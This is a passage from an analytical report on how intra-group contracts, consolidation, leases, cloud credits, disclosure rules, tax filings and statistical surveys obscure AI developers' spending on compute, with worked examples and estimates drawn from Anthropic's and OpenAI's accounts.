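Large groups consist of many legal entities, often in different countries, and each may have to publish its own accounts. Those accounts can be informative, but they reflect the contracts between the entities as much as the work each entity does.

Under a contract research agreement, one subsidiary pays another to do research. The paying subsidiary typically owns the results and bears the loss if the research fails, while the one doing the research receives a fee, often its costs plus a margin. The OECD notes that these agreements range from detailed programmes set by the paying subsidiary to broad freedom for the researchers, and that tax authorities need to look at who makes the decisions in practice.

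Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on staff, needs $3 billion of computing and earns a 10% markup on its costs. If it buys the computing from a sister company, its accounts show $4 billion of costs and $4.4 billion of income. If its parent provides the chips free, its accounts show only $1 billion of costs and $1.1 billion of income. The OECD describes a similar arrangement in contract manufacturing, where the customer may supply the raw materials. Anyone reading the accounts of a research subsidiary, such as Google DeepMind's British company, needs to know who paid for the chips.

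The same gap appears when one affiliate owns chips that another uses. The owner records the capital expenditure and depreciation, and the user records a service charge, or nothing if it uses the chips for free. In their separate accounts, the owner can therefore look like a data-centre business with no models, while the user looks like an AI laboratory with hardly any computing.

A payment can also cover several things at once. The OECD gives the example of a licence fee that includes technical assistance. Similarly, a subsidiary might pay one fee for the right to use a model, the compute to run it and the engineers who maintain it. A single fee means fewer invoices, but an outsider cannot tell how much of it pays for compute.

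In a cost contribution arrangement, often called a cost-sharing agreement, several companies fund a project together and each gets rights to the results. The definition in TPcases' *B.6. Cost Contribution Arrangements* also allows companies outside the group to join. Under the OECD's guidance, each participant's share of the contributions must match its share of the expected benefits. A company that does the research but gets no rights to the results is a contractor and cannot be a participant.

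Suppose a parent company carries out all $3 billion of the development in the example, and a foreign affiliate expects 40% of the benefits, so it pays the parent $1.2 billion. If the parent deducts this payment from its costs, its accounts show only $1.8 billion of development. If it doesn't, an outsider who adds the parent's $3 billion to the affiliate's $1.2 billion gets $4.2 billion and overstates the spending by 40%.

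Netting can hide even more of the spending. If the affiliate had instead provided chip time worth $1 billion for the project, it would owe only $0.2 billion in cash, and a reader who saw only that payment would miss most of its contribution. The OECD regards this kind of netting as a useful simplification because it replaces many separate payments, but the companies must still value each contribution properly.

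The shares also depend on forecasts, since a model may earn money years after its training. The OECD warns that tax authorities may struggle to check the assumptions behind such forecasts. They would presumably struggle more with frontier models, whose future uses even developers find hard to predict.

Groups probably use cost sharing more for developing models than for running data centres. Bullen (2026), in a consultation response on the website of the Norwegian law firm Wiersholm, reports having "rarely (if ever)" encountered cost contribution arrangements for services. In Bullen's experience, groups usually have a shared-services agreement instead, often with a price based on cost and divided using an allocation key. This is only one practitioner's account, but it fits what Alphabet describes. The OECD cautions that charging through an allocation key can obscure the link between the payment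 and the service.

### Why internal charges vanish from the group's accounts

A parent company publishes consolidated accounts, which combine all the companies it controls as if they were a single business. In the market-price example, the chip-owning subsidiary records $16 billion of revenue and its users record $16 billion of expenses. The group's accountants cancel both entries, leaving the $10 billion that the pool cost.

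Consolidated accounts leave out sales between companies in the same group because a group cannot make money by selling to itself. Without this rule, a group could inflate its sales by having its subsidiaries rent the same chips to each other. But the rule also removes the entry that would show how much computing the group's AI laboratory bought from other subsidiaries.

The internal price disappears, but the group must still divide the $10 billion between research and development and the cost of revenue. An internal decision about idle time can therefore affect a published figure. In the example, research and development would include $3.75 billion for the pool if the users shared the cost of idle time, but only $3 billion if serving were charged for it.

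Consolidation also removes internal profit from the recorded value of equipment. If one subsidiary makes a chip for $5,000 and sells it to another for $15,000, the group records the chip at $5,000, while an outside customer who paid the same price would record it at $15,000. Alphabet, which uses TPUs of its own design and also sells TPU systems, probably records less depreciation than a developer that bought equivalent computing equipment from a supplier at a markup.

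A merger can even remove the merged companies' past dealings with each other from the accounts. SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, and xAI had bought the social network X the year before. Elon Musk controlled all three companies, so the accountants treated the mergers as a reorganisation and rewrote the earlier accounts as if the companies had already been combined. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this eliminated all past transactions between them, and that SpaceX does not provide separate accounts for xAI or X.

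Dealings with Tesla remain visible because Tesla is outside the group, even though Musk also runs it. For instance, SpaceX reports that xAI bought $506 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2025. If Tesla had been a subsidiary, that purchase would also have disappeared from the consolidated accounts.

### Leases and separate financing companies

AI chips are expensive enough that some companies ask investors to buy them, then rent the chips from those investors. This spreads the payments over several years and leaves more cash for other things. It also changes which line of the accounts the cost appears in.

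Suppose a group needs $6 billion of chips for six years. If it buys them with its own cash, it records $6 billion of capital expenditure and $1 billion of depreciation a year. If a financing company buys the chips and rents them to the group for $1.3 billion a year, the group may record no capital expenditure and a $1.3 billion annual expense. The extra $0.3 billion a year is in effect interest, at a rate of about 8%.

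In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back. Under American accounting rules, this counts as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the equipment. Otherwise it is a "failed" sale and leaseback for accounting purposes, and the seller keeps the equipment in its accounts and treats the money it received as a loan. In the invented case, the yearly cost would then be $1 billion of depreciation plus an average of $0.3 billion of interest, recorded in two separate places.

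SpaceX has done this with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. Subsidiaries of xAI have three equipment leases with Valor, with payments totaling about $20.2 billion over the lease terms. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, so the group still bears much of the risk.

The accounting makes the yearly cost hard to follow. SpaceX's subsidiaries paid $885 million under the leases in 2025, but SpaceX recorded only $66 million of interest on the Valor deal that year. Most of the rest presumably repaid the loan, while SpaceX recorded the cost of the chips as depreciation. Its segment figures include depreciation but not interest, so the AI segment's operating costs omit part of what the group pays for its chips.

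The omitted part could become large. SpaceX recorded a debt of about $5.4 billion for the second Valor deal, and payments under the second lease total $6.6 billion. If both figures cover the same equipment, the difference of roughly $1.3 billion is presumably mostly financing costs.

A group can also arrange for a separate company to borrow money, build a data centre and lease it to the group, as Meta has done with outside investors. Groups usually do this to raise more money than they want to borrow directly. If the group does not control the separate company, the group's accounts show its lease and other commitments, but not the full construction cost or that company's debts. Control does not always require a majority of the votes. Under American rules, a group may have to consolidate a company if contracts give it power over the important decisions and a significant share of the gains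 or losses.

### Cloud credits for a part-owned developer

Cloud companies sometimes invest in AI developers that are also their customers, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. An investor can provide part of the money as cloud credits, which the developer spends on the investor's chips. The developer gets computing it would have had to buy anyway, and the investor gains a customer and keeps more of its cash.

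Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer it does not control, with $1 billion in cash and $4 billion in computing credits. The cloud company spends $2 billion to provide the computing that the credits cover. As the developer uses the credits to train its models, it records $4 billion of computing expenses. The cloud company would typically record an investment and, as the credits are used, $4 billion of revenue and $2 billion of costs. Those costs come from serving a customer, so they do not add to its research and development expense.

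The two companies do not consolidate their accounts, so the transaction remains in their accounts, but it is easy to misread. The cloud company's research spending includes none of this computing, and adding both companies' costs gives $6 billion for computing that cost $2 billion to provide. It would be better to count the spending once, under the developer that directs the research, and report the investor's support separately.

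If the cloud company later bought control of the developer, the accountants would cancel the revenue and count the $2 billion cost as part of the group's own research and development, even though the chips would be doing the same work for the same researchers.

### Is any of this deliberate?

Alphabet's and SpaceX's filings show that large groups use pooled infrastructure, allocation keys and complicated leases, but not that anyone chose these arrangements to conceal spending on frontier models. Most have an obvious commercial purpose, and many are common in businesses unrelated to AI.

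Companies also have incentives to make their development spending look smaller or larger. A company may want it to look small if it is close to a regulatory threshold or its investors are worried about costs. A company that wants to attract researchers or impress investors may prefer a large figure, and tax can encourage one too, because governments often offer tax breaks for research. SpaceX recorded $602 million of research tax credits for 2025, though these covered the whole group, including its rockets.

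SpaceX's removal of the construction cost from its draft is similarly weak evidence. Companies revise such documents many times, and SpaceX may not have wanted Anthropic, its tenant and competitor, to know what the data centre cost.

Tax authorities have a reason to check transfer prices between countries, because a group that overcharges a subsidiary in another country reduces the profit that country can tax. Other internal allocations often escape this check. For example, no tax authority has the same interest in whether a group charges idle chips to research or to serving when both are in the same country.

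An unexplained change of method would be a better reason for suspicion than a complicated structure. If the invented group stopped splitting the cost of idle time and charged it all to serving, its reported development cost would fall by 20%, from $3.75 billion to $3 billion. Outsiders could correct for the change if they knew about it, but from the two figures alone they would think the group had cut back on research.

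## What do accounting, tax and statistical rules already require?

Under American rules, a listed company that changes how it measures a segment's profit must describe the change and its effect. This helps only with costs the company charges to a segment. No general accounting rule requires a company to report what it spends on training AI models, and the nearest figures come from rules written for other purposes.

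### Segments follow what the chief executive reviews

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets accounting rules for American companies. Its segment reporting rules, ASC 280, are based on the idea that investors should see a business the way its managers do. KPMG's *Segment reporting* (2025) divides the process into four steps. First, the company identifies its chief operating decision maker, the person or committee that allocates resources and judges results. Second, it identifies its operating segments, and may combine similar ones if it qualifies. Third, it determines which segments it must report. Fourth, it discloses the required figures for each.

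Most corporate AI laboratories probably fail the second step because they are not operating segments. An operating segment is a part of the company that can earn revenue from its business, has its own financial information, and has results that the decision maker regularly reviews. A laboratory that only supplies models to the group's other businesses is normally a department, like the legal team. One that sells its models could qualify, but only if the decision maker reviews its results separately. SpaceX has an AI segment, for example, but Alphabet does not.

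Size is less of an obstacle to separate reporting, because a company has to report any operating segment that passes one of three 10% tests, based on revenue, assets, and profit or loss. If a group's profitable segments earn a combined $20 billion, a laboratory that loses $3 billion passes the profit-or-loss test, because its loss is more than 10% of that total. But the tests apply only to operating segments, so a company need not report a much larger laboratory separately if managers treat it as a department.

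Relying on managers' own reports costs companies little, because they already have the numbers, and makes it harder for them to invent flattering divisions for the public. But it also makes companies hard to compare, because two groups with identical laboratories can publish quite different figures if only one chief executive gets a separate report on the laboratory.

IFRS 8, the international counterpart, is nearly the same, with the same kind of decision maker and the same 10% tests. Listed groups in the European Union and many other places follow it. It requires companies to disclose certain items for each segment, such as depreciation and material expenses, if the profit figure the decision maker reviews includes them. It has no direct equivalent of the broader expense rule that the FASB added in 2023.

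The FASB made that addition, ASU 2023-07, after investors asked for more detail about segments' costs. Companies must now disclose each segment's "significant segment expenses" in both annual and interim reports. According to PwC, the rule covers an expense if it is significant to the segment, is included in the segment's reported profit, and is either regularly given to the decision maker or easy to compute from information that is. For example, if a chief executive regularly receives a segment's revenue and the share spent on computing, say 30%, the company can't omit the computing cost just because the chief executive wasn't given a dollar amount.

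The rule could reveal training costs if a company has an AI segment and its chief executive regularly receives a report with a line for training compute. Otherwise, it probably won't. EY (2024) notes that the amendment did not change how companies identify their segments. RSM's *FASB issues final standard on segment reporting disclosures* explains that shared and allocated costs can qualify, but that management decides which expenses are significant. A company could therefore satisfy the rule with a single infrastructure line that combines training and serving.

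Unallocated costs are a bigger gap. If a company does not allocate a cost to any segment, that cost is not part of any segment's profit, so the company does not have to disclose it as a segment expense, however large it is. Alphabet leaves the computing costs of its general AI models unallocated.

BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures* notes that companies need not reconcile segment expenses with the line items in the group's income statement. Even if a company disclosed a segment's computing expense separately, readers could not tell how much of it the group had recorded as research and how much as cost of revenue.

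### Research expense and its coming breakdown

American companies must also disclose their total research and development expense for each period under a rule called ASC 730. The total includes salaries, materials, contract research, depreciation on equipment with other possible uses, and a reasonable share of overheads.

If a company classifies its compute correctly, the total should contain nearly all of its development compute. The total is therefore an upper limit, though often a very loose one. Under the international standard IAS 38, however, companies expense research immediately but must record development spending as an asset once it meets certain tests, such as technical feasibility and likely future benefits. Part of a model's cost could then reach the income statement years after training.

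The total will soon become more useful because ASU 2024-03, which the FASB issued in November 2024, requires companies to break down their main expense headings in the notes to the accounts. *Details on FASB's New Public Company Expense Disclosures* (Forvis Mazars, 2024) lists the categories, which include employee compensation, depreciation, inventory purchases and the amortisation of intangible assets (the equivalent of depreciation for things like patents).

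According to KPMG's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* (2025), the rule applies to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026 and to interim periods in years beginning after 15 December 2027. CFO Dive reported that the FASB reworded the date to avoid confusion but did not postpone it. A company that reports on a calendar year will publish its first expense breakdown in early 2028, in its report for 2027, unless it adopts the rule early.

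The invented company from the discussion of denominators has $20 billion of research expense and $3 billion of development compute. Suppose it trains partly on its own chips and partly on rented ones, and applies the rule.

| Research and development expense | Published | Frontier development compute included (not published) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | $11bn | $0 |
| Depreciation | $4bn | $1.8bn |
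| Amortisation of intangible assets | $1bn | $0 |
| Everything else | $4bn | $1.2bn |
| Total | $20bn | $3bn |

A reader would learn that depreciation on the chips used for frontier research was at most $4 billion, a much tighter limit than $20 billion. At a company whose other research needs few machines, a sudden rise in research depreciation would be quite good evidence of more training. Mondaq's *AI Is Reshaping Technology’s Capital Architecture And The Accounting Conversation Is Following* relays a complaint from the Wall Street Journal that investors struggle to see where rising depreciation sits in the income statement, and the breakdown should answer much of it.

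The new rule requires less detail about rented chips and electricity because neither has its own category. Both would generally fall under the remaining expenses, which the company only has to describe in words. If the invented company sold its chips and rented the same number, its research depreciation would fall by $1.8 billion, which would look like a cut in training.

### Affiliates, leases and commitments

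Related-party rules, ASC 850 in America and IAS 24 internationally, exist because a company might not bargain hard with its own owners or managers. They require it to disclose material dealings with affiliates, major shareholders, directors, and companies over which it has significant influence, including the amounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's securities regulator, also requires listed companies to disclose most dealings above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest.

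Related-party disclosure rules can reveal what a company spends on compute when the supplier is related to the group but outside it, for example when the chief executive's other business rents chips to the company. The company does not have to explain what it used the chips for, and it can leave out transactions that are eliminated on consolidation. For part-owned developers, disclosure depends on how much influence the investor has. A cloud company with 30% of a developer's voting shares would usually have significant influence and have to disclose its transactions with the developer. A cloud company with a small non-voting stake might not have to, even if it supplied the same amount of computing.

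Companies also disclose spending they have committed to. A lease goes on the balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the asset, but the tenant must also disclose significant leases that it has signed but that have not yet started. Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had about $1.09 trillion of these future leases in August 2026, and about $285 billion of leases already on their balance sheets, according to StartupCafe's *Companiile mari de tehnologie își asumă obligaţii de peste 1.000 miliarde dolari*, a Romanian report of Reuters figures.

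The Federal Reserve later made a wider count and found that seven companies had more than $3 trillion of commitments that their balance sheets did not show as debt, according to UA.News' *ФРС США виявила понад $3 трлн позабалансових зобов’язань у сфері ШІ*, which cites an article in Fortune. Over $2 trillion of this came from contracts with guaranteed payments and from promises to compensate owners if an asset lost too much value. The Federal Reserve warned against comparing the total directly with debt, because it had not discounted future payments to their present value.

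Such figures are useful early signs of how much computing a company expects to have, but poor measures of its spending on training. Oracle's future leases total $260 billion over terms of 15 to 19 years, or roughly $14 billion to $17 billion a year, and Oracle rents much of its capacity to cloud customers. Amazon's $137 billion includes warehouses, offices and aircraft.

### Materiality and the SEC's questions

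Companies can omit a required detail if it is not material, meaning a reasonable investor would be unlikely to consider it important. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb of 5% of profit. For Alphabet, which had $129 billion of operating income in 2025, that is about $6.5 billion, more than many training programmes cost.

SEC staff have warned since 1999 against using a percentage alone to judge whether an item is material. Among other things, they tell companies to consider whether the item concerns a part of the business that management has described as important to its operations or profits, as several large groups have described frontier AI. But materiality mostly narrows what other rules require. American law requires a company to disclose only what a specific rule demands or what it needs to add to keep its other statements from misleading people, even if investors would like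 to know more.

In management's discussion and analysis, or MD&A, a company has to judge which changes in its costs are material and explain them, along with any known trends likely to affect it. Troutman's *AI Token Costs and MD&A Disclosure* (2026), written by a law firm for companies that buy AI services, argues that volatile usage charges may belong there. It also advises companies that track AI usage internally to consider whether the measure is a key performance indicator that they should disclose. A developer that tracks its accelerator-hours could reasonably consider the same question, although a sentence saying that computing costs rose because of AI would often be enough to meet the MD&A requirement.

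SEC staff review company filings and send comment letters when they want an explanation. In one letter, reported by the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, they asked Oracle to explain a 209% rise in capital expenditure. Such a letter can lead Oracle to explain more fully why its total spending grew, but it does not require the company to separate training from other spending. National Law Review's *SEC Comment Letters Are Still Telling Even as Volume Falls* (2026) found that far fewer exchanges were public by late 2025, partly because the SEC was slower to release them. The lack of a published letter about training costs is therefore weak evidence that nobody at the SEC has asked about them.

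Financing has had more attention. In May 2026 Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that AI data centres were raising many accounting questions (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*, 2026). She wanted investors to be able to see how the parts of a single deal fit together. That would help them work out what a data centre costs, but not what share of it the company's researchers use.

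Raymond Gillis (2026), a private individual in Massachusetts, made a more direct proposal in *Petition for Rulemaking Pursuant to SEC Rule 192*. He asked the SEC to make companies with material AI infrastructure disclose the age, book value and expected life of their chips. They would also report how much capacity they used for customers' work, internal production, and research and development, and how much was reserved or idle.

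The usage figures would be a large improvement on anything the current rules require. With them, a reader could estimate that research accounted for $3 billion of the hypothetical $10 billion pool, before adding any share of the idle time. But the research category would still include work unrelated to frontier models, and Gillis allowed for grouping the figures to protect trade secrets. He also did not ask for a separate AI segment. Anyone can file such a petition, and the SEC does not have to adopt it.

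Official standard-setters were working on topics other than compute spending. PwC (2026) lists the FASB's work in mid-2026 as including environmental credits, hedging, pension plans and help in applying the new expense breakdown. The SEC was considering a move to half-yearly reporting, which would give outsiders fewer figures each year.

### What tax authorities see

Tax returns contain details that published accounts do not. American companies claim a federal research credit on Form 6765. Eligible costs include researchers' wages, supplies, part of the payments to outside researchers, and rent for computers used in research. A developer that trains on another company's cloud can often count the rent as a research cost if the work meets the law's other conditions.

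Depreciation on a company's own chips does not qualify. If two laboratories each use $3 billion of computing for the same eligible research, one that rents everything could enter $3 billion of computer rent, while one that owns everything would enter nothing. A company must also subtract any rent that it or another member of its group earns from substantially identical equipment. Rent that one subsidiary pays another for chips the group owns does not count either. The form is therefore much more informative about a specialist developer that rents its computing than about a diversified company with its own cloud business.

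The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, has added a section that divides research costs by "business component", meaning the product, process or software the company is trying to improve. It includes an entry for computer rental. The section was optional for the 2024 and 2025 tax years, and the IRS planned to require it of larger claimants from 2026. If a company listed a frontier model as a component, the IRS would receive a figure for the computing rented to develop it.

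The public does not see these returns. A company's accounts may show its total research credit, but readers cannot work out the spending from it. Under a common method, the credit before other adjustments is 14% of the amount by which this year's eligible costs exceed half of their average over the previous three years. A company with $20 billion of costs and an average of $10 billion gets $2.1 billion, as does one with $22.5 billion of costs and an average of $15 billion.

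Large multinational groups also file country-by-country reports, which tax authorities use to spot profits shifted to low-tax countries. For each country, a group reports its revenue, profit, tax, staff and tangible assets, and lists its subsidiaries and their main activities. A group that reports few employees and billions of dollars of tangible assets in a country might well have data centres there, but the report does not separate computers from buildings or show what the computers are used for.

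These reports are mostly confidential, but the European Union now requires large groups with a substantial presence there to publish a version for financial years that began on or after 22 June 2024. The public version leaves out tangible assets, the most useful item for locating chips.

### The official survey of business research

The American government has asked companies about AI research since 2018. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, ran the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey with the Census Bureau. Companies must answer by law, and their individual answers are confidential.

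In 2023, companies spent $62.4 billion of their own money and $2.4 billion from others on AI research they performed in the United States, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. The total was about 9% of the $722 billion of research they performed in the country. AI research came to $28.9 billion in 2021, according to NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, and NCSES put it at $37.0 billion for 2022.

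A rise of 75% in one year fits the surge of interest after ChatGPT, but the exact figure is uncertain because more than half of the 2023 estimate comes from statistical adjustments for missing answers. NCSES reports that, among companies already known to do research, respondents accounted for 94% of the surveyed research, measured by size, so many of them presumably returned the survey but left the AI question blank. It notes that some companies' accounting systems cannot produce certain figures and that other companies have a policy of not providing them. Companies were legally required to answer, but that was evidently not enough to produce a reliable estimate.

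The definition also covers far more than frontier models. NCSES describes AI as the "branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent", and its examples include digital assistants, systems that sort objects, website recommendations and sales forecasts.

The survey also does not isolate computing within AI research. For research that companies paid for and carried out in the United States or bought from others there, it records $24.1 billion of depreciation and amortisation and $11.0 billion of rent for facilities and equipment. Neither figure has an AI breakdown, and a company might record rented cloud computing under purchased services instead of rent. The survey also collects data on capital expenditure for research, which came to $38.0 billion in 2023, but not on how much of it was for AI.

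The results arrive slowly. NCSES published the 2023 figures in September 2025, and its *Schedule of Release Dates* gave 29 October 2026 for the 2024 figures. EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026) reported that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis were still using 2023 data in mid-November.

The Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)* reports that the survey ended after the 2024 round and that its questions have moved to the Annual Business Survey. The move required changes to the questions, according to The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Requested on Revising the Annual Business Survey* (2026). Later figures may therefore not be comparable with earlier ones.

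The OECD has a faster measure, built from the quarterly reports of 60 of the world's largest research spenders. Their research spending grew by 13.9% after inflation in the year to the first half of 2026, and by 23% among software and computer services companies, according to IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). Spending grew fastest at Nvidia, Meta and Samsung Electronics. The OECD linked these three companies' increases to frontier AI, but it had to infer the connection from the companies' reports.

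## What do Anthropic and OpenAI show about how a specialist developer spends?

Specialist developers are a useful benchmark for diversified companies because their accounts cover little besides frontier AI. Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus it filed to sell shares on the stock market. OpenAI has filed a prospectus only confidentially, but journalists have seen its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025.

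### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Its revenue was $16.286 billion, and it made an operating loss of $693 million.

Anthropic does not disclose how much of that compute went to training, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates it by subtraction. The article subtracts the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's model, for paying customers, from total compute. It also subtracts an allowance for free users. The remainder is the compute for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

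| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | Reported |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | Reported |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | Reported |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12bn | At most $0.64bn | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20bn | At least $5.93bn | Inferred by subtraction |
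| Inferred amount as a share of compute | About 51% | About 66% | Inferred |

The "at least" seems justified, because if the cost of revenue includes anything besides compute, such as customer support, the subtraction removes too much and the true remainder is larger. The allowance for free access also looks generous. For the first half of 2025, it nearly equals the entire $120 million that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships, a figure reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

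However, $5.93 billion is a minimum for a category that also includes staff use of Claude for work unrelated to building models. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, so much of the internal use probably counts as development.

Nobody outside Anthropic can divide the remainder any further, because Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how it splits the cost between training, research and serving. So even a company that does little besides AI needs a rule for dividing its compute costs, and readers have to trust that rule. Anthropic also pays for compute as it becomes available, whether or not customers use it that month, so it has to decide which category to charge for any idle time. There was probably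 little idle time, since Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had.

Anthropic's total compute cost rose to 3.8 times its level a year earlier. The cost of serving customers rose to 2.3 times its earlier level, and the inferred cost of training, research and internal use rose to about five times. Revenue rose to fourteen times its earlier level. Compute fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

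The choice of denominator matters here too. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total operating costs of about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use rose from about half of compute spending to two-thirds over that period, but their share of total operating costs barely changed, from 36% to about 35%. One reason is that Anthropic's non-compute costs grew quickly, especially the fees it pays to companies that sell Claude for it.

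### The third quarter, and what a dollar buys

Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, shows that it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Revenue was $17 billion, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

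Part of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), but demand exceeded what it had booked, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. If the short-term price were 50% above the long-term one, for example, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under a long-term contract. A year-on-year comparison in dollars would then count the $1.7 billion difference in price as extra computing.

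It is also unclear whether that extra cost should be charged to serving or research. Anthropic bought the expensive capacity because customers wanted more, which is a reason to charge it to serving. But in a shared pool, a customer's request may run on a cheap chip while an experiment runs on an expensive one. If Anthropic charges both activities the average price, some of the cost of meeting customer demand is counted as research spending.

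*Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, questions whether developing models is really separate from serving them. It points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Traditional software companies can sell the same product for years, but Anthropic has to keep developing new models to keep its customers. As an illustration, OnlyCFO moved half of the research and development expense into the cost of revenue, which lowered Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue) from about 85% to 55.5%.

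That is a good reason for investors not to treat training as optional, but not a reason to merge the two in a compute report, because the spending on training still happens before the sale and the model may fail. The drop in the margin in the illustration also implies that Anthropic's research and development expense was about $9.7 billion in the half-year, so the $5.93 billion of compute would be roughly 61% of it. Most of the rest is presumably staff.

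### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of AI companies' finances, obtained OpenAI's audited figures, and the Financial Times independently verified them. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports revenue of $13.07 billion and the following costs.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn |
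| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.5bn |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn |
| Total | $12.48bn | $34bn |

None of these headings is a compute figure, but the accounts break down what OpenAI paid Microsoft, a major shareholder that supplies much of its computing. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion. It recorded $10.59 billion of this as research and development, $6.05 billion as cost of revenue and most of the rest as sales and marketing. Zitron believes the research payments were most likely for training. They probably also cover experiments, since OpenAI would run both on rented chips.

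If all of these payments were for computing, about 62% of the computing OpenAI bought from Microsoft went to research and development, and 35% to serving. The 62% is close to the 66% inferred for Anthropic, but it doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's conclusion, based on reported figures, that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2025 as $16.3 billion across all suppliers, which is less than the audited payments to Microsoft alone. Either those payments include something besides computing, or the earlier report missed some of the spending. The audited figure is more reliable for the total.

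Leaked figures are sometimes closer. The same documentation uses a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi, later reported a figure of $7.3 billion from the draft prospectus. The leaked figure was about 7% lower, though the two may not cover exactly the same costs.

If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, consolidation would remove these payments, and with them the best evidence of how OpenAI's computing divides between research and serving.

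### How much goes on final training runs

Neither company's accounts separate final training runs from the research that comes before them. The best-documented estimate is still Epoch AI's, which put final runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

The total came from reports in The Information and the New York Times. OpenAI had reportedly spent $1.8 billion on inference and $3 billion on training, along with $1 billion for research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so that the research compute OpenAI bought in 2024 cost $2 billion. It then combined training and research into a single figure of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company distinguished between them.

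Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs had cost. OpenAI usually trains a model some months before releasing it, so the estimate covers models that came out between roughly the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had satellite images and other evidence about the data centre, so it multiplied the number of chips by the time and the rental price:

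| GPT-4.5's final run | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The run would have cost about $130 million if every low estimate were right and about $1.2 billion if every high one were. Both extremes are unlikely because the errors would all have to go in the same direction. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives about $390 million, which would be most of the $500 million for all the final runs.

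For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into a cost. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 25% of that speed, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations would take about 22 million chip-hours and cost $44 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI put GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. It was much less sure about the first reasoning models. It estimated that their additional training took 1% to 30% of the compute used for the models they were built on.

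The $5 billion is uncertain too. OpenAI prepared the underlying documents for investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a forecast. If it was spreading the cost of its research compute over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion, and the final runs would be about 8% of it. The audited accounts that came out later give the estimate some support. In 2024 OpenAI recorded $7.81 billion of research and development and $2.65 billion of cost of revenue. These totals could include $5 billion and $1.8 billion of compute respectively, plus staff and other costs.

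Two Chinese specialist developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for them and found that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models. Without the final runs of those models, the share would be about 12%, although the total would still include the cost of researching them. Z.ai's total leaves out research on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower.

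These are shares of spending. Final runs would make up a larger share of computing operations, because chips do less useful work per hour during experiments, when jobs fail or wait for one another.

The finding that most of the money goes on work other than final training runs seems sound, because it would hold even if the figures were quite far off. The exact shares are much less reliable. Applying OpenAI's share of one tenth to Anthropic's $5.93 billion would give about $600 million for final runs in the first half of 2026, but that assumes a ratio from 2024 still holds at a different company, even though developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

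### When the supplier is also an investor

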